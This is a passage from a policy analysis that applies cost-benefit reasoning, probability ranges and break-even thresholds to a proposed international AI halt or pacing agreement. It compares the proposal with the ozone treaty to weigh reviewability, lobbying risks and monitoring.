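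Most of the suggested side effects of an AI agreement fail that test. Inspections could build trust between the United States and China, or they could lead to accusations of cheating, and each outcome has its own causes. By contrast, an analyst can ignore how the negotiations affect which diplomats happen to meet and marry.

#### Using a range of probabilities

For cases with reasons on both sides, Greaves explores the idea of using a whole set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose that nobody can say whether the chance of harm in the invented example is nearer 30 or 70 per cent. If the side effect is either +s or −s, and q is the chance that it is harmful, then:

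expected value = 70 + s × (1 − 2q)

| Size of the side effect | Value if the chance of harm is 30% | Value if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94 | 46 |
| 175 | 140 | 0 |
| 300 | 190 | −50 |

With a side effect of 60, the agreement is worth signing at every probability in the range, so the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If the side effect is above 175, whether to sign depends on which probability one picks. Greaves considers several rules for that situation. Under the most permissive, signing and refusing are both acceptable, because neither is better at every probability. Under the strictest, neither is acceptable, so the rule cannot guide a government that has to do one or the other. She also allows that the sceptics may be right that people should settle on their best single estimate.

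### Listing side effects and setting bounds

When nobody knows the probabilities of side effects, an analyst can ask how bad the effects would have to be to change the decision. In the table's invented example, the benefit minus the cost is 70, so the side effects would have to do more than 70 of expected net harm to change the decision.

| Chance of the harm | Size at which it cancels the 70 |
|---|---|
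| 50% | 140 |
| 10% | 700 |
| 1% | 7,000 |

Anyone who claims that a side effect should stop the agreement then has to argue that a harm of that size is plausible. Supporters who claim that a side effect makes an otherwise bad agreement worthwhile should likewise have to argue that a large enough benefit is plausible. The table also shows that effects should not be dropped merely because they are unlikely, since a 1 per cent chance of a very large harm can still determine whether the agreement is worthwhile.

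The method works for real proposals even when the inputs are poor. On the guess that frontier AI would prevent a tenth of cancer deaths, a twenty-year halt would cost at most about 20 million lives. There are about 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that the halt's only benefit is a lower chance that AI kills everyone. The two sides are equal when:

reduction in risk = 20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

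A single 90-day wait would lose about 250,000 lives, which a reduction of only 0.003 points would offset. If frontier AI would instead prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the twenty-year halt would lose 600 million lives and the threshold would rise to about 7 points.

All three figures count only people alive today, and they count every death equally. Cancer mostly kills older people, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would lower the thresholds, and so would counting future generations. Abuse of the monitoring system would raise them.

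Much of the argument over side effects is about the size of the direct benefit. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so for them a halt that worked would easily pass even the 7-point threshold. Someone who believes a halt would reduce the risk by only a tenth of a point should reject it because of the medical losses alone, but could still accept a 90-day wait.

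### What the power to revise is worth

So far the harm in the example has been fixed. Suppose instead that the members review the agreement after a few years and, if the side effect has turned out to be harmful, change the rules so that the total loss is 20 instead of 60:

100 − 30 + (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 20) = 90

The power to revise raises the value of the agreement from 70 to 90, although the direct benefit, the cost and the odds have not changed. It helps because the members keep a good surprise and cut short a bad one. In general:

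value of revision = chance of harm × (harm without revision − harm with revision) − cost of the reviews

The example leaves out the cost of the reviews. If the members notice the harm only half the time, revision adds 10 instead of 20. If nobody can undo or limit the harm, revision adds nothing, and the agreement is worth 70 again.

A harm can be impossible to correct for three reasons. It may last too long, as with the CFC-12 that will stay in the air for a century. It may weaken the people who would have to correct it, as when an agency with sweeping powers blocks attempts to reduce those powers. Or it may come from the same thing as the benefit, as with the ship-fuel rule. Sulphate particles leave the air within days or weeks, and the cooling would soon return if ships went back to dirty fuel, but the pollution would return too. HFCs were easier to deal with, since members could restrict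 them without bringing back CFCs.

Members of an AI agreement could partly correct its medical harm by adding exceptions for tools that design drugs or proteins. This would stop further losses but would not help patients who had already died. Algorithmic progress is harder to reverse, because nobody can undo the discovery of a training method that researchers found in response to a computing limit. Monitoring may be intrusive, but a halt cannot work without it, so, as with the sulphur, members could reduce it only by weakening the agreement.

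Refusing to sign may also be irreversible. If a company builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, governments will not get another chance to negotiate. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to be cautious about signing and, for those who believe such a superintelligence is a real danger, about waiting too.

### Which of the ozone treaty's advantages AI would share

The value of 90 depends on reviewers finding the harm and members acting on it. The ozone treaty's members could do both because they had independent measurements, regular reviews, rules they could change quickly, money for poorer countries and substitutes for many of the gases.

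The hardest part of valuing an AI agreement's side effects would be measuring them. Under the ozone treaty, air samples helped find breaches and also revealed a harmful side effect, the growth of HFCs. Inspectors of an AI agreement could count chips and operations in the data centres they monitor, which would help them find breaches, but no instrument can detect a medicine that researchers failed to discover. Reviewers would have to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, using indirect signs such as the number of medical projects refused an exception.

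Regular reviews are the Protocol's easiest feature to copy, but every four years would be too slow for AI. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year, they fall 81-fold in four years, and a sensible limit set at one review would be nearly meaningless by the next. The parties to an AI agreement would need to review its limits at least once a year, and perhaps before each new generation of models.

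Members could also give themselves a power to make adjustments like the ozone treaty's, which bind everyone without a new ratification. It might let them change the number of operations at which a limit starts, but not extend the agreement to new kinds of AI. It is doubtful that governments would accept this, because AI matters to national security in a way that refrigerants never did.

A fund could reduce some harmful side effects by paying for approved medical models, or for security in countries that cannot afford it. Substitutes would help less than they did with CFCs, because specialised AI can provide only some of the benefits that a limit on AI would prevent.

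These conditions favour a pacing law over a halt. A law that requires a wait before each new model gives governments frequent chances to notice mistakes, and a wait that proves too long delays models by months. Under a halt, the members would learn little about frontier models because nobody would be building them. They could still loosen a rule that was too strict, but if the supporters of a halt are right, loosening it too far could kill everyone. A pacing law might therefore come close to the 90 in the example, while a halt would gain much less from revision, so its value would have to come from its direct benefit.

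### Who controls the revisions

The calculation assumes that members revise the agreement only to reduce harm, but the power to revise also lets companies lobby for weaker limits and governments extend their control. If lobbying reduced the direct benefit by a fifth, from 100 to 80, the agreement's value would fall from 90 to 70, the same as if nobody could change it. If the power to revise instead created a 10 per cent chance of an abuse that does 300 of harm, the expected loss would be 30 and the agreement would be worth 60, less than if nobody could change it.

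Even the ozone treaty had milder versions of this problem. Countries that used more HFCs in the reference years received higher limits, and the exemption for feedstock remained for decades after its assumptions stopped being true. The stakes are higher with AI, and the industry is richer. Established companies could support a lower training limit once they had their own models to sell. Under the MIRI draft, whoever controls the list of approved training methods could decide what researchers may study.

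An AI agreement could guard against expansion as the ozone treaty does, by allowing quick adjustments to numerical limits but requiring a separately ratified amendment to widen its scope. It could also expire unless members renewed it, which would protect against emergency powers becoming permanent, but developers could then prepare to resume restricted work as soon as it lapsed.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's advice on forecasts also applies to reviews. They credit the fairly good record of American cost-benefit analysis to technical skill, insulation from politics and accountability to the public, and they recommend outside scrutiny and rewards for accurate forecasters. An AI agreement could follow this advice by having one body assess the side effects and another decide on the rules. Outside scrutiny would be harder to arrange, because much of the evidence about frontier AI would be commercially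 or militarily secret, whereas any country can sample the air. Outsiders often couldn't tell a justified change from a self-interested one.
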